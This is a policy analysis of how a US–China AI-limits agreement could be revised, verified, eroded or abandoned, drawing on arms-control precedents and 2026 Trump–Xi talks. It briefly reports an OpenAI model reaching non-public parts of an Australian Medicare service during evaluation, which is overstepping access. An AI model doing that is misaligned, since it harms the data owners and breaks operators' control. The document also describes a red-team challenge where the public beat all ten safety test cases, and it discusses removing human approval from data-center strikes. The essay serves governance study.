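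### Conditions for loosening a limit

Finke examines what should allow the parties to raise a cap. Earlier treaties offer little help with this question. Finke looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defense, the climate and the ozone layer, and none listed specific conditions under which it would end because it had succeeded.

Finke rates the options by how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave, and whether they have worked before. An expiry date is easy to verify but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is a much more accurate condition, but harder to verify. Counting AI accidents falls between the two, and someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause accidents on purpose.

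An example from Finke shows how easily a precise condition can mislead. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had used the original test as its condition for raising the cap would have raised it before anyone discovered the weakness.

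Finke therefore recommends leaving the conditions until later. The cap would apply for five years, during which a new international organization would work out when it would be safe to relax it. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This gives scientists time to learn what safety requires while the cap is in force. But better algorithms would greatly loosen the cap over those five years. The parties would need a way to lower it during that time, but Finke's conditions only allow it to be raised. The expiry date would also help whichever side was better prepared to race, because that side could refuse every proposal and wait for the agreement to end. Finke warns that companies confident the agreement would end could use its final months to prepare for faster development.

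### Who has to agree to a change

With two parties, the choice of voting rule makes little difference. A majority requires both votes, so either side can block a change. If one side's vote counted for more, that side would win every time, and the other would never sign. Only other countries could break a tie, and the critic doubts that the United States or China would let them.

Scher and colleagues accept this. On their two-country council, each side can block any new decision and veto the technical body's changes to thresholds and definitions.

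Vetoes have a cost when the parties need to add a restriction. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on tamper-resistant processors for AI chips, observe that if everyone must approve a new rule, the member most willing to take risks sets the standard for all of them. The problem gets worse as more members join. They also consider a system in which a change needs a certain share of the votes. Suppose it needs seven out of ten. A state with four votes can block anything, so the United States and China would each demand four, leaving two for the rest of the world. This would again amount to two vetoes. (The Montreal Protocol's rule of separate majorities for developed and developing countries also gives each group a veto.)

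*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies more on voting. Under *Article XIV*, the treaty's technical staff can change definitions and methods if a majority of the executive council agrees. Changing the purpose of an article or the voting rules requires an amendment. A third of the members must support considering it, and it fails if any member votes against it. When the council recommends an amendment, members have 90 days to object, and silence counts as consent, which saves time because dozens of governments don't have to reply. A single objection still stops the amendment, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention an objection to a change in the chemical lists only sends the decision to the full conference.

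A lot would therefore depend on what counts as a definition. The council might be able to ban continual learning quickly, over China's objection, by adding it to the definition of restricted research. China would argue that such a large change needed an amendment, which it could block. *Article XIV* names nobody to decide which procedure applies, and China would want that settled before it signed.

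### Which rule applies during a dispute

The United States and China would probably each insist on a veto, so the default (what happens to a limit if they don't agree) matters more than the voting rule. The default determines which side has a reason to reach a deal quickly.

Under Scher and colleagues' rules, delay helps a country that wants looser limits on compute but hurts one that wants to use new training methods. If the council can't agree to change a compute threshold, the old number stays, and it steadily becomes less restrictive as better algorithms allow more capable models to be trained with the same compute. For training methods, the technical body keeps a whitelist, and any training run above 10²² operations may use only the methods on it. A new method is therefore forbidden in those runs until the body adds it, and either country can veto the addition.

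The director-general, who heads the technical body, can also change a compute threshold or the boundaries of forbidden research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. This emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Scher and colleagues don't specify whether the director-general could impose it again, or whether one country could use its general veto to cancel it on the first day. An agreement would need to settle both questions, because a government under pressure would immediately look for such gaps.

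Aarne and Petrie describe a more drastic default, in which the chips enforce the rules. Each set of rules expires after, say, three months. If the governments haven't approved a replacement or extended the old set by then, the chips stop working or fall back to a much stricter set.

| If the parties can't agree | Proposal | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| The old compute threshold stays | Scher and colleagues | The side that wants a looser cap |
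| A new method stays forbidden in larger training runs | Scher and colleagues | The side that wants the ban |
| The agreement ends | Finke, after five years | The side better prepared to race |
| Chips stop or obey stricter rules | Aarne and Petrie | The side that depends less on AI |

There is a good argument for making a limit easier to tighten than to loosen, because governments can end a mistaken pause but can't withdraw a training method that labs have already published. Suppose that wrongly permitting a dangerous practice does twenty times as much harm as wrongly suspending a safe one. Suspending a practice is then better whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. Few new methods for frontier models would come with enough evidence to show that the chance is lower than that.

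One objection is that each government would suspend whatever its rival did best. An agreement could limit this by applying every suspension to both countries, setting an end date, and giving each side only a few suspensions a year. These rules would discourage abuse but not prevent it, because a government might be willing to give up a method that its own labs weren't using.

Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet in the other direction, where the parties start with strict rules and can only relax them. More countries might join if they knew they would never face new demands. But as algorithms improved, even small computations that the original rules allowed could become dangerous, and the parties could not tighten the rules in response.

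### The continual-learning dispute under two procedures

The treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt frontier development altogether. To see what its procedures could do for Plan A, imagine that the two countries adopted them but set the thresholds high enough for frontier training to continue. The dispute might then go like this:

1. On day 1, the United States formally notifies China and the council of its concern. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain what the company is doing.
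2. On day 6, the United States takes the matter to the council, which can ask the technical body to collect documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution.
3. On day 14, the director-general decides that waiting would be dangerous and adds continual learning to the list of prohibited research for thirty days.
4. On day 44, the ban needs the approval of both countries to continue. China refuses, and it lapses.

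During those six weeks, the time horizon of the best models would have grown by about a third. The Chinese company could now go back to small experiments, but it still couldn't use continual learning in any large training run, because the method isn't on the whitelist. The United States could veto adding it, and American inspectors would have to approve every such run in writing. China would therefore have to offer something to get the method approved. In Plan A's version, the Americans instead have to bargain for a ban while the research continues.

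The whitelist has a loophole for models that keep learning after release. Such a model might receive thousands of small updates, each far below the monitoring threshold. The parties would need to count all the updates to a model together, but they might easily overlook this until someone had built such a system.

Suppose the United States and China had adopted the chips that Aarne and Petrie propose. The chips accept new rules only if both governments have signed them with a cryptographic key, and the current set expires in six weeks. The United States drafts a new version that stops the chips from training a model further after its release, but China won't sign it.

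In the basic design, a majority of the governments that hold keys can extend the old rules, so no single government can block an extension. But with only two governments, a majority means both. The United States could refuse to extend the rules, and in six weeks the chips in both countries would stop or fall back to the stricter rules. The two presidents couldn't quietly let this deadline slip, as trade negotiators have often done. But China might not believe the American threat, because the United States would be switching off its own AI services over one line of research. If one signature were enough for an extension, China could renew the old rules by itself every quarter and never concede anything.

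Aarne and Petrie mention a variation that would make the threat more believable. The rules could treat chips used for AI research differently from chips that serve the public. If the governments failed to agree, frontier research would stop in both countries, but hospitals and businesses would keep the models they already used. Each government could tolerate that for a while but would still have a reason to settle.

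The weak points are mostly technical. The chips are still a proposal, and Aarne and Petrie concede that it is hard to write rules a chip can check by itself. Continual learning might look much like the ordinary retraining companies do for customers. A government could sign the new rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for a few of its data centers. Chips could report which version of the rules they were running, but the government might claim that any missing chips had been lost in transit. The two countries would also have to keep renegotiating which chips needed the special processor, because no chip can stop a country with its own factories from leaving the processor out.

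### Rules that two rivals might sign

The whitelist handles the dispute better than the expiring rules do, and it needs no new chips. Its main problem is that it covers too much. Frontier labs constantly change their training methods, and a government that could veto every change would soon trade its approval for unrelated favors. The vetoes would also do more harm to the country that invented more methods. At present that is probably the United States, so it would be hard to persuade Washington to accept the rule.

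A narrower version would apply only when the inspectorate reported that a new method made the existing safety tests unreliable. Labs in both countries could then continue small experiments with the method, but nobody could use it in a frontier model for up to a year unless both governments agreed. The suspension would end early if a lab developed tests for the new method and the inspectors confirmed that they worked. A company that wanted to sell a continual learner would have a strong financial reason to pay for that research.

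This would answer much of the critic's objection. An official deciding whether to sign would know that the most the other side could do through the procedure is delay the large-scale use of a risky method for a year, and that the other side would have to give it up too. Neither government could impose a permanent ban, and neither would have to threaten anyone's data centers to get a hearing.

Plan A's fourth premise would also become easier to satisfy, because the suspension would keep the practice out of frontier models while the two countries tried to settle the dispute. But if they still disagreed after a year and nobody had found a reliable test, the suspension would end and the presidents would have to talk again. By then the Chinese company might have a method that worked well in small experiments, and since Plan A makes research public, every covert project would have it too.

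## How an adjustable agreement could erode or collapse

A second round of negotiations between the presidents would test Plan A's fifth premise, that the agreement survives revision. One government would probably get less than it wanted, and would have to accept the result, leave the agreement or secretly break it. The agreement could also weaken without either government deciding to end it.

### Four kinds of failure

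The parties might gradually loosen the 10²⁶ cap themselves. If companies persuaded both governments to raise it by 10% at every quarterly review, it would reach almost seven times its original level after five years, though nobody had ever proposed a large increase. Transparency helps a little, because scientists in either country can add up the increases and object, but it won't stop the increases if both governments want them. Similarly, in several of the disasters that the AI Futures Project imagines for its own plan, the monitoring works, but regulators defer too much to the companies, or officials approve a weak safety case because they want to believe in it. One safeguard would be a limit on the total increase since signature, which the parties could exceed only by amending the treaty.

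In a deadlock, the cap stays the same while better algorithms make it obsolete. Total research transparency would show both governments how obsolete it had become. That strengthens the argument for lowering the cap, but the side that gains from delay can see the same evidence and may refuse to compromise. Better defaults help more, such as a cap that falls by formula until the parties agree on something else.

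Transparency helps most against secret violations. If inspectors know what nearly every large data center is doing, a state can cheat only with chips the inspectors haven't found, which limits the scale of the violation.

Transparency does much less to prevent open withdrawal, which is visible without inspectors. Seeing that a rival is complying removes one reason to leave, but a government that fully understands a deal may still stop wanting it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the failure to extend New START largely to the war in Ukraine and to American worries about China's nuclear buildup. Better inspections in Russia would have changed neither. Under Plan A, a departing state would also keep every algorithm it had learned from the others.

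### What Plan A's co-authors expect

The AI Futures Project devotes a supplement to how its deal might decline. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the project estimates a roughly 48% chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. The co-author behind the estimate puts the risk over the first five years at 35–40%, with wide error bars, and thinks collapse and impairment contribute about equally.

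These figures imply a risk of about 8–10% a year in the first five years and 3–4% a year after that, so the deal would be most fragile while it was new. That fits the co-author's guess that capable AI systems would help the parties develop technology to stabilize the deal.

The numbers are personal judgments, and the precedents don't narrow them down much. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander mentions the START treaties, which lasted a few decades, and the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years. An annual risk based on the START treaties would be around 3%, while one based on the Iran deal would be more than a third.

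The co-authors also expect a complete halt to be less stable than their own plan. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, they think the parties have to keep moving forward and give the public some of the benefits. A supporter of the halt could reply that "no new frontier models" is an obvious line to defend, whereas a ceiling that has already moved six times has no natural stopping point. Both effects seem real, though nobody has measured them.

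Another co-author gives a 20% chance that, within ten years, a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the parties to respond. The team has modeled the question, but this figure is the co-author's overall judgment. It draws on a colleague's median forecast that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. The co-author thinks an American project could divert a similar share, though the team has studied that less, and adds that perhaps neither country will try. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone who appears to be on the team writes that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading labs had before the deal.

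If the two risks were independent, the deal would have about a 40% chance of avoiding both for ten years. The same co-author puts the chance of a great future at 95% if the parties carry out Plan A well for a decade, 50% if they use only crude compute caps for that long, and 20% with no slowdown. If a failed deal leaves the same 20% chance as no slowdown, the overall chance under Plan A is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20%, or 50%, the same as for crude compute caps that were certain to last the decade. Eight years of good research before the deal failed might raise that chance, while eight years of building data centers might lower it.

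### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions. Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Before the sanctions ended, it shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia.

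The inspections were among the most intensive that any country had accepted. The IAEA monitored the enrichment plants continuously and followed uranium from the mine onward. If Iran objected to inspectors visiting a suspicious site, it could delay them for at most 24 days. Within that period, any five of the eight participants could require Iran to admit the inspectors, and the United States and its European partners held five votes.

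Most of the limits on Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, would expire after about ten years. The limits on how enriched its uranium could be and how much it could hold would expire after fifteen. The agency would monitor centrifuge production for twenty years and uranium ore for twenty-five, so other countries would still see much of what Iran was doing after the limits expired.

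The deal also had a "snapback". If a participant complained of a serious breach and talks failed, the United Nations Security Council had thirty days to vote to keep the sanctions lifted. Without such a vote, the old sanctions would return. Russia could have vetoed new sanctions against Iran, but it couldn't block the return of old ones, because any other permanent member could veto the resolution to keep them lifted.

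The IAEA reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water in 2016. President Trump objected to the terms because the main limits would expire and nothing in the deal covered Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. In January 2018 he gave the Europeans until May to address his objections. American and European diplomats spent months negotiating a supplementary agreement without Iran, but didn't finish it. On May 8 Trump withdrew from the deal and began restoring American sanctions, which also deterred most European companies from doing business with Iran.

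Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then broke them in steps. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback, less than two months before their right to do so expired, and the sanctions returned in late September. Iran, Russia and China called this invalid. Perry World House writes that, as of November 2026, American and Israeli efforts to destroy the nuclear facilities and force Iran to negotiate away the program had not succeeded.

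The Iran deal failed even though the inspectors did their job. They could show whether Iran was obeying the rules, but the dispute in Washington was over whether the rules were good enough. Friedman argues that under Plan A, too, monitoring can detect a violation but can't give a state a reason to keep accepting the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change.

Making the agreement adjustable probably wouldn't have satisfied Trump, who had campaigned against the whole deal and wanted to be rid of it. But the expiry dates were one of his main complaints, and a regular procedure for extending them, with something for Iran in return, would have given Washington an alternative to leaving. The talks in early 2018 were a poor substitute because Iran, whose obligations would have changed, didn't take part.

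The problem was worse because leaving was easier for the United States than for Iran. The United States could restore its sanctions with a signature, while Iran had given up tonnes of uranium that took years to replace. The snapback also punished only Iran. When the United States tried to use it in 2020, most of the Security Council replied that the United States had lost that right by leaving the deal. Under Plan A, the United States would make the concession that is hardest to take back, because it can't unpublish an algorithm.

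Inspectors kept their wider powers in Iran until February 2021, almost three years after the American withdrawal, so other governments could watch each step Iran took and had time to respond. Iran then cut back the inspectors' access, and they knew much less by the time its program was most advanced. An AI agreement could put inspections in a separate treaty with its own term, so that a quarrel over one limit wouldn't immediately end them. The inspections might not last three years, but a few months of knowing what a former partner was doing could prevent a panic.

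### Why extra chips make a breakdown more dangerous

Iran could expand its enrichment only gradually. After Plan A's buildup of data centers, an AI race could resume much faster than before.

Tom Davidson of Forethought estimates how much faster an intelligence explosion would be if the agreement broke down later. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A breakdown in 2033 would then lead to an explosion 25 times as fast as one in 2030, and a breakdown in 2040 to one about 600 times as fast.

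A commenter on Forethought's essay objects that more chips can't shorten some waits, such as a week-long wait for the result of an experiment. The last column below allows for this by assuming that such waits make up a tenth of the original year.

| Year of breakdown | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of a one-year explosion at Davidson's rates | Length if a tenth of the year can't shrink |
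|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Same | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100-fold | 15 days | 50 days |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | Less than a day | 37 days |

The objection greatly changes the most extreme figure, but even 37 days is very little time for two governments that have just stopped cooperating. However, if the deal had lasted ten years, researchers would probably know much more about keeping AI systems under control when the explosion began.

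How much the chips matter also depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion was 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't add much risk. But if the risk was 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented the explosion, the buildup could make a fairly safe situation dangerous.

Banned software would also accumulate. Companies under Plan A could research new algorithms and would have to publish them, even if the parties then banned their use. If the parties banned continual learning in 2031 and nine other methods by 2036, any state that left the deal could start using all ten at once. Each successful case-by-case ban would therefore increase what a government could gain by leaving.

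Davidson leans toward the opposite order, in which the parties freeze the supply of chips first and let software improve slowly. This order has drawbacks. Software is more likely than chips to leak to covert projects, and software improvements may make models harder to understand, whereas extra chips would let developers use large models that reason in readable text. But a limit on chips is easy to loosen, since the parties could decide later to build more data centers. Tightening it would be very hard, because they would have to persuade companies to demolish data centers they had already built. This is a strong argument for freezing chips first in an adjustable agreement.

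### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A addresses this by making the new chips easy to destroy. In *AI 2040*, the two countries deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction." After the deal begins, the United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its new ones in Canada, next to the United States. Each country's chips need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running.

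The co-authors want each country's data centers close to the rival, because distant ones would be harder to destroy. If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the other's data centers, and an owner that can't defend its own would destroy them to keep the rival from taking them. Both countries would then fall back on a smaller stock of chips that they have kept out of reach, in roughly the same proportions as before the deal. But the countries might instead fight over the data centers, one side might manage to keep its own, or both might decide that destroying them wasn't worth the trouble.

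The name recalls nuclear deterrence, but Forethought argues that in this case fear of retaliation would protect the cheater. Russia refrains from firing its missiles at the United States because the United States would fire back. By the same reasoning, China wouldn't punish American cheating by destroying American data centers, because the United States would destroy China's.

China might even end up further behind if it punished American cheating. In the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%, but the protected stocks are split 80% to 8%. China would therefore go from more than half of America's computing power to a tenth of it. China would do this only if it was convinced that a fast intelligence explosion was worse than losing the race. To keep the United States from quickly rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and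 robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

There is also the problem of knowing when to act. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that AI has no equivalent of a radar screen full of missiles. Suppose a serious breach happens in 2% of years, inspectors detect 90% of them, and they raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the breach is real is only

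0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049) ≈ 27%.

A sensible leader would hesitate to give up most of the country's AI industry on those odds and would ask for more evidence. If the explosion takes two weeks, waiting for it may decide the outcome.

The lack of a clear signal also makes the threat easier to misuse, as the same critic fears. A government that wanted to weaken its rival could claim to be acting for safety. A Chinese leader would have to consider that any future American president might use this power in a trade dispute or on a whim. Friedman adds that countries have more reason to move first when nobody can protect their data centers. Nuclear deterrence is stable partly because submarines survive an attack, so a government can wait. A country that expected to lose its data centers anyway would be tempted to seize or destroy the other side's first.

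Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval. This would deal with the hesitation but also remove the people who might recognize a false alarm. As a milder option, a government could withhold the encrypted messages for a few days while inspectors investigated, and the chips would still be there if the alarm turned out to be false. Governments would be far more likely to use this option, though it would fail if a cheater had found a way to keep its chips running without the messages.

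### Notice periods, snapbacks and fallbacks

Friedman prefers to start with narrow obligations and concessions that each side can reverse, along with withdrawal periods and outside help with disputes. Several earlier agreements include versions of these measures.

A state can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after three months' notice. The United States gave six months' notice before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. The Iran deal, a political commitment rather than a ratified treaty, required no notice.

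During the notice period, the limits stay in force and the inspectors stay in place, so the other side can prepare without falling behind. Six months' notice would be worth a lot when the best models' time horizon triples in that time. North Korea showed why the notice clause needs careful wording. In 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In 2003 it announced that it needed to wait only one more day to withdraw.

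Domestic law can slow an exit too. In 2023 the US Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar law for an AI agreement would make a withdrawal like Trump's harder, though no court has yet tested the NATO law.

**Automatic return to stricter limits.** The Iran snapback restored penalties, but an AI agreement could restore a limit instead. Suppose two countries raise a cap from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. For the next two years, either could file a complaint, and the cap would return to 10²⁵ after thirty days unless both agreed to keep the higher number. A government might accept a looser limit more readily if it knew it could undo a mistake. This rule would be a good defense against gradual loosening. Because the stricter cap would apply to both countries, neither could use the rule to hold back only its rival.

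The stricter limit couldn't undo past training. A lab that had trained a model with 10²⁶ operations would still have the model, so the parties would also need a rule about whether the lab could keep using it. And a government that had decided to leave would ignore the stricter limit along with the rest of the agreement.

The parties could agree in advance on fallbacks, meaning commitments that would remain if the main agreement failed. Scher and colleagues plan to build up to their full treaty in stages, and the fallbacks could follow similar stages in reverse. If the two countries could no longer agree on a capability ceiling, they would go back to a plain compute cap. If that failed too, they would still announce large training runs and keep a hotline open.

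Ad hoc agreements already have some of this protection, because one can lapse while the others continue. The Iran deal tied everything to one exchange of limits for sanctions relief, so losing the relief led to the collapse of the limits. But a single bargain also lets a government that loses on one issue gain on another, which gives it a reason to stay. A sensible compromise would be to negotiate the limits as a package and keep inspections and emergency contacts outside it.

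| Remedy | Failure it helps with most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum for all increases | Gradual loosening | The parties can still amend it |
| Cap that falls by formula | Deadlock | Needs an agreed measurement |
| Notice period | Open withdrawal | A departing state may not wait |
| Return to a stricter limit | Gradual loosening | Can't undo training |
| Agreed fallback | Open withdrawal | Protects much less than the full deal |
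| Compute destruction | Hidden breach and withdrawal | Governments may not carry it out, or may misuse it |

The softer remedies depend on governments having months to respond. They might have that long with 2030's stock of chips, but with a hundred times as many, a state that ignored its six-month notice period could finish an intelligence explosion before the period ended. Other states would have little besides the threat of destruction to stop it. If the two countries want the softer remedies to remain usable when the deal fails, they would have to limit the growth of computing power from the start.

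## Whether governments could take the first steps

To limit the growth of computing power from the start, the United States and China would have to show each other how much they have. Plan A's sixth premise is that they would do this and open their labs before knowing what limits would follow. By December 2026, the two governments had agreed to discuss AI, to set up a way of warning each other about incidents and, according to an American official, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They had not announced any agreement to let each other's inspectors into labs or data centers.

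### Four stages, and where a state might stop

Plan A needs most of this access to be agreed at once, but a treaty could also be built in stages. Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and confidence-building, then move to verification, and finally to binding commitments. They accept that governments don't yet have the political will for the full treaty, but want measures ready in case that changes.

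Neither government could be sure that the other would complete every stage, so each stage has to be worthwhile on its own. The examples in this table are only illustrations.

| Stage | Example | What a state has if the process stops here | What it has given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Reports on incidents and safety rules | Warning of problems its own labs may soon meet | Hints about how capable its models are |
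| Confidence-building | A hotline and advance notice of large training runs | Less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack | The timing of its main projects |
| Verification | Inspectors who count chips | A good idea of its rival's computing power | The same information about itself |
| Commitments | A cap on training runs | A limit it can check | The freedom to build stronger models |

A hotline is useful even to governments that will never sign a treaty, so a state could stop after the first two stages and still benefit. It is harder to persuade governments to accept verification, because inspections reveal a lot, the equipment takes years to develop, and most of the benefit comes only when there is a limit to enforce. A government that doubted the last stage would ever come would probably stop at the hotline. One way around this is to attach a very loose limit to the first inspections,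 such as a cap neither country expected to reach for a year. Inspectors would then have a rule to check, and neither side would have to give up a model it was planning to build.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would end the American lead in AI and that verification might leak secrets. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. A government that thought the chance was near zero would have little reason to go beyond the hotline.

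### What Trump and Xi have agreed

According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a Manila Times report, President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi has said that the technology must develop under human control. The two presidents have met three times this year and are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

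Chinese scholars were hopeful after the first meeting, in Beijing in May. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) said the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries, and long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. The dialogue planned for September took place during trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive.

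Western analysts expected less from the Washington summit a few days later. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, saw little hope of a deal. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the worst risks. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was similarly doubtful but did not rule out a deal.

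China and the US have agreed to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" and to set up a communication channel for incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House statement is almost the same, except that it calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Neither government's wording on AI, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), includes a limit or a right to inspect anything. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

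In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same report states that when Trump agreed to the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

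After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him once as saying the rule covers "any military decisions" and once as saying it covers only "major military actions". The narrower version would allow an AI system to launch a small strike by itself.

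Either version goes further than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new understanding will work. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because software that waits for an officer's approval looks much like software that doesn't, and an officer could approve every suggestion within two seconds without really considering it.

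| Step | What kind of step it is | What it lets one government see of the other's AI work |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | A commitment to talk | Whatever officials choose to say |
| Incident channel | A commitment to create a means of warning | Whatever the other side chooses to report |
| Exchange of testing practices | An American expectation | Test methods, if it happens |
| Humans in military decisions | A commitment, as Bessent describes it | Nothing |

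The incident channel comes closest to giving either side new information, but it still lacks rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident, or what should happen after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

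A recent case shows why the missing rules matter. In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during internal training and evaluation. Australia's government learned of this only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). If a close American ally waited three months to hear about a breach of its own computers, China can't expect much from a channel with no deadline. The channel also depends on labs telling their own governments promptly.

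### Why the leader has more to lose

Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, has warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). An official who believes this will be very reluctant to show China how American models work.

Suppose American labs have ten secret methods and Chinese labs have six, and four of these are the same. The Americans then know six methods the Chinese don't, and the Chinese know two that the Americans don't. If they trade these one for one, after two trades the Americans have twelve and the Chinese have eight. The American lead is still four, and both sides know more about what the other is doing. But China now has no new methods to offer, so every further American disclosure shrinks the lead, and complete openness removes it.

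Equal exchanges of research would therefore stall early unless China offered something else in return for the remaining research. For example, it could let inspectors count its chips or relax its controls on the minerals that chipmakers need.

The United States would give up much less by declaring its own chips. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmaking is probably many years behind. Chinese engineers could copy a training method soon after reading about it, but knowing how many chips the United States has wouldn't help them make better ones.

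Declaring chips would be harder for China. It would have to show which labs depend on American hardware, including any hardware that arrived in breach of US export controls. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened those controls and extended them to overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Beijing would reasonably want a promise that Washington wouldn't use the declarations to decide whom to target next. China could also argue that it has already made the first disclosure, because DeepSeek and other Chinese labs publish their models' weights and Americans can test the models without permission.

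### Threats and bargaining chips

China has another reason to hesitate, because a slowdown could keep it behind the United States. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China into a mutual deal.

A threat would work by changing what China can expect without a deal. Suppose both governments think the American lead will otherwise stay at six months. A deal that also keeps it at six months makes China safer but no stronger, so China may hold out for better terms. If tighter chip controls would stretch the lead to a year without a deal, the same deal looks much more attractive.

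This works only if Washington would hold back the controls in return. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, Rhodium Group contrasts a transactional approach to controls with robust enforcement, and considers a middle path more likely than either. For Salib's purpose, a middle path could be the worst of the three, because China would suffer from the controls without being confident that a concession would end them.

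The offer may also be losing value. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it can buy under license, because it is trying to build its own supply. A better chip might tempt China more, but selling one would reduce the advantage that gives Washington its leverage.

A threat could also confirm Beijing's suspicions about American motives. In September, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed American calls for pacing as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Singer (2026) attribute this partly to China's fierce opposition to American containment of its economy. Singer thinks China's position may change if its own companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their models. That seems more promising than pressure, though it could come late.

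Cold War precedents that reassure Americans may not reassure Chinese officials. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow needed more than ten years after the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis to work up to coordinating on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". One remark doesn't establish a policy, but a Chinese official who sees arms control as a step toward Soviet collapse will want an AI agreement to improve on the Cold War model.

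### The case for signing nothing

Some Americans think the talks should stop well short of a treaty. Before the May summit, *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, recommended discussing shared concerns and setting up crisis channels, but avoiding any binding limit. R Street fears that the country that keeps its promises will fall behind the one that doesn't.

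Two earlier arms treaties serve as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the main naval powers. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, after the others had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programs in history.

The second case is stronger, but it mostly shows the danger of relying on promises without inspection, since the convention has never had inspectors. The naval treaty went better than R Street suggests. Japan had to give two years' notice to withdraw, so the limits bound it until the end of 1936, and other countries could see battleships being built. The United States later outbuilt Japan by a wide margin.

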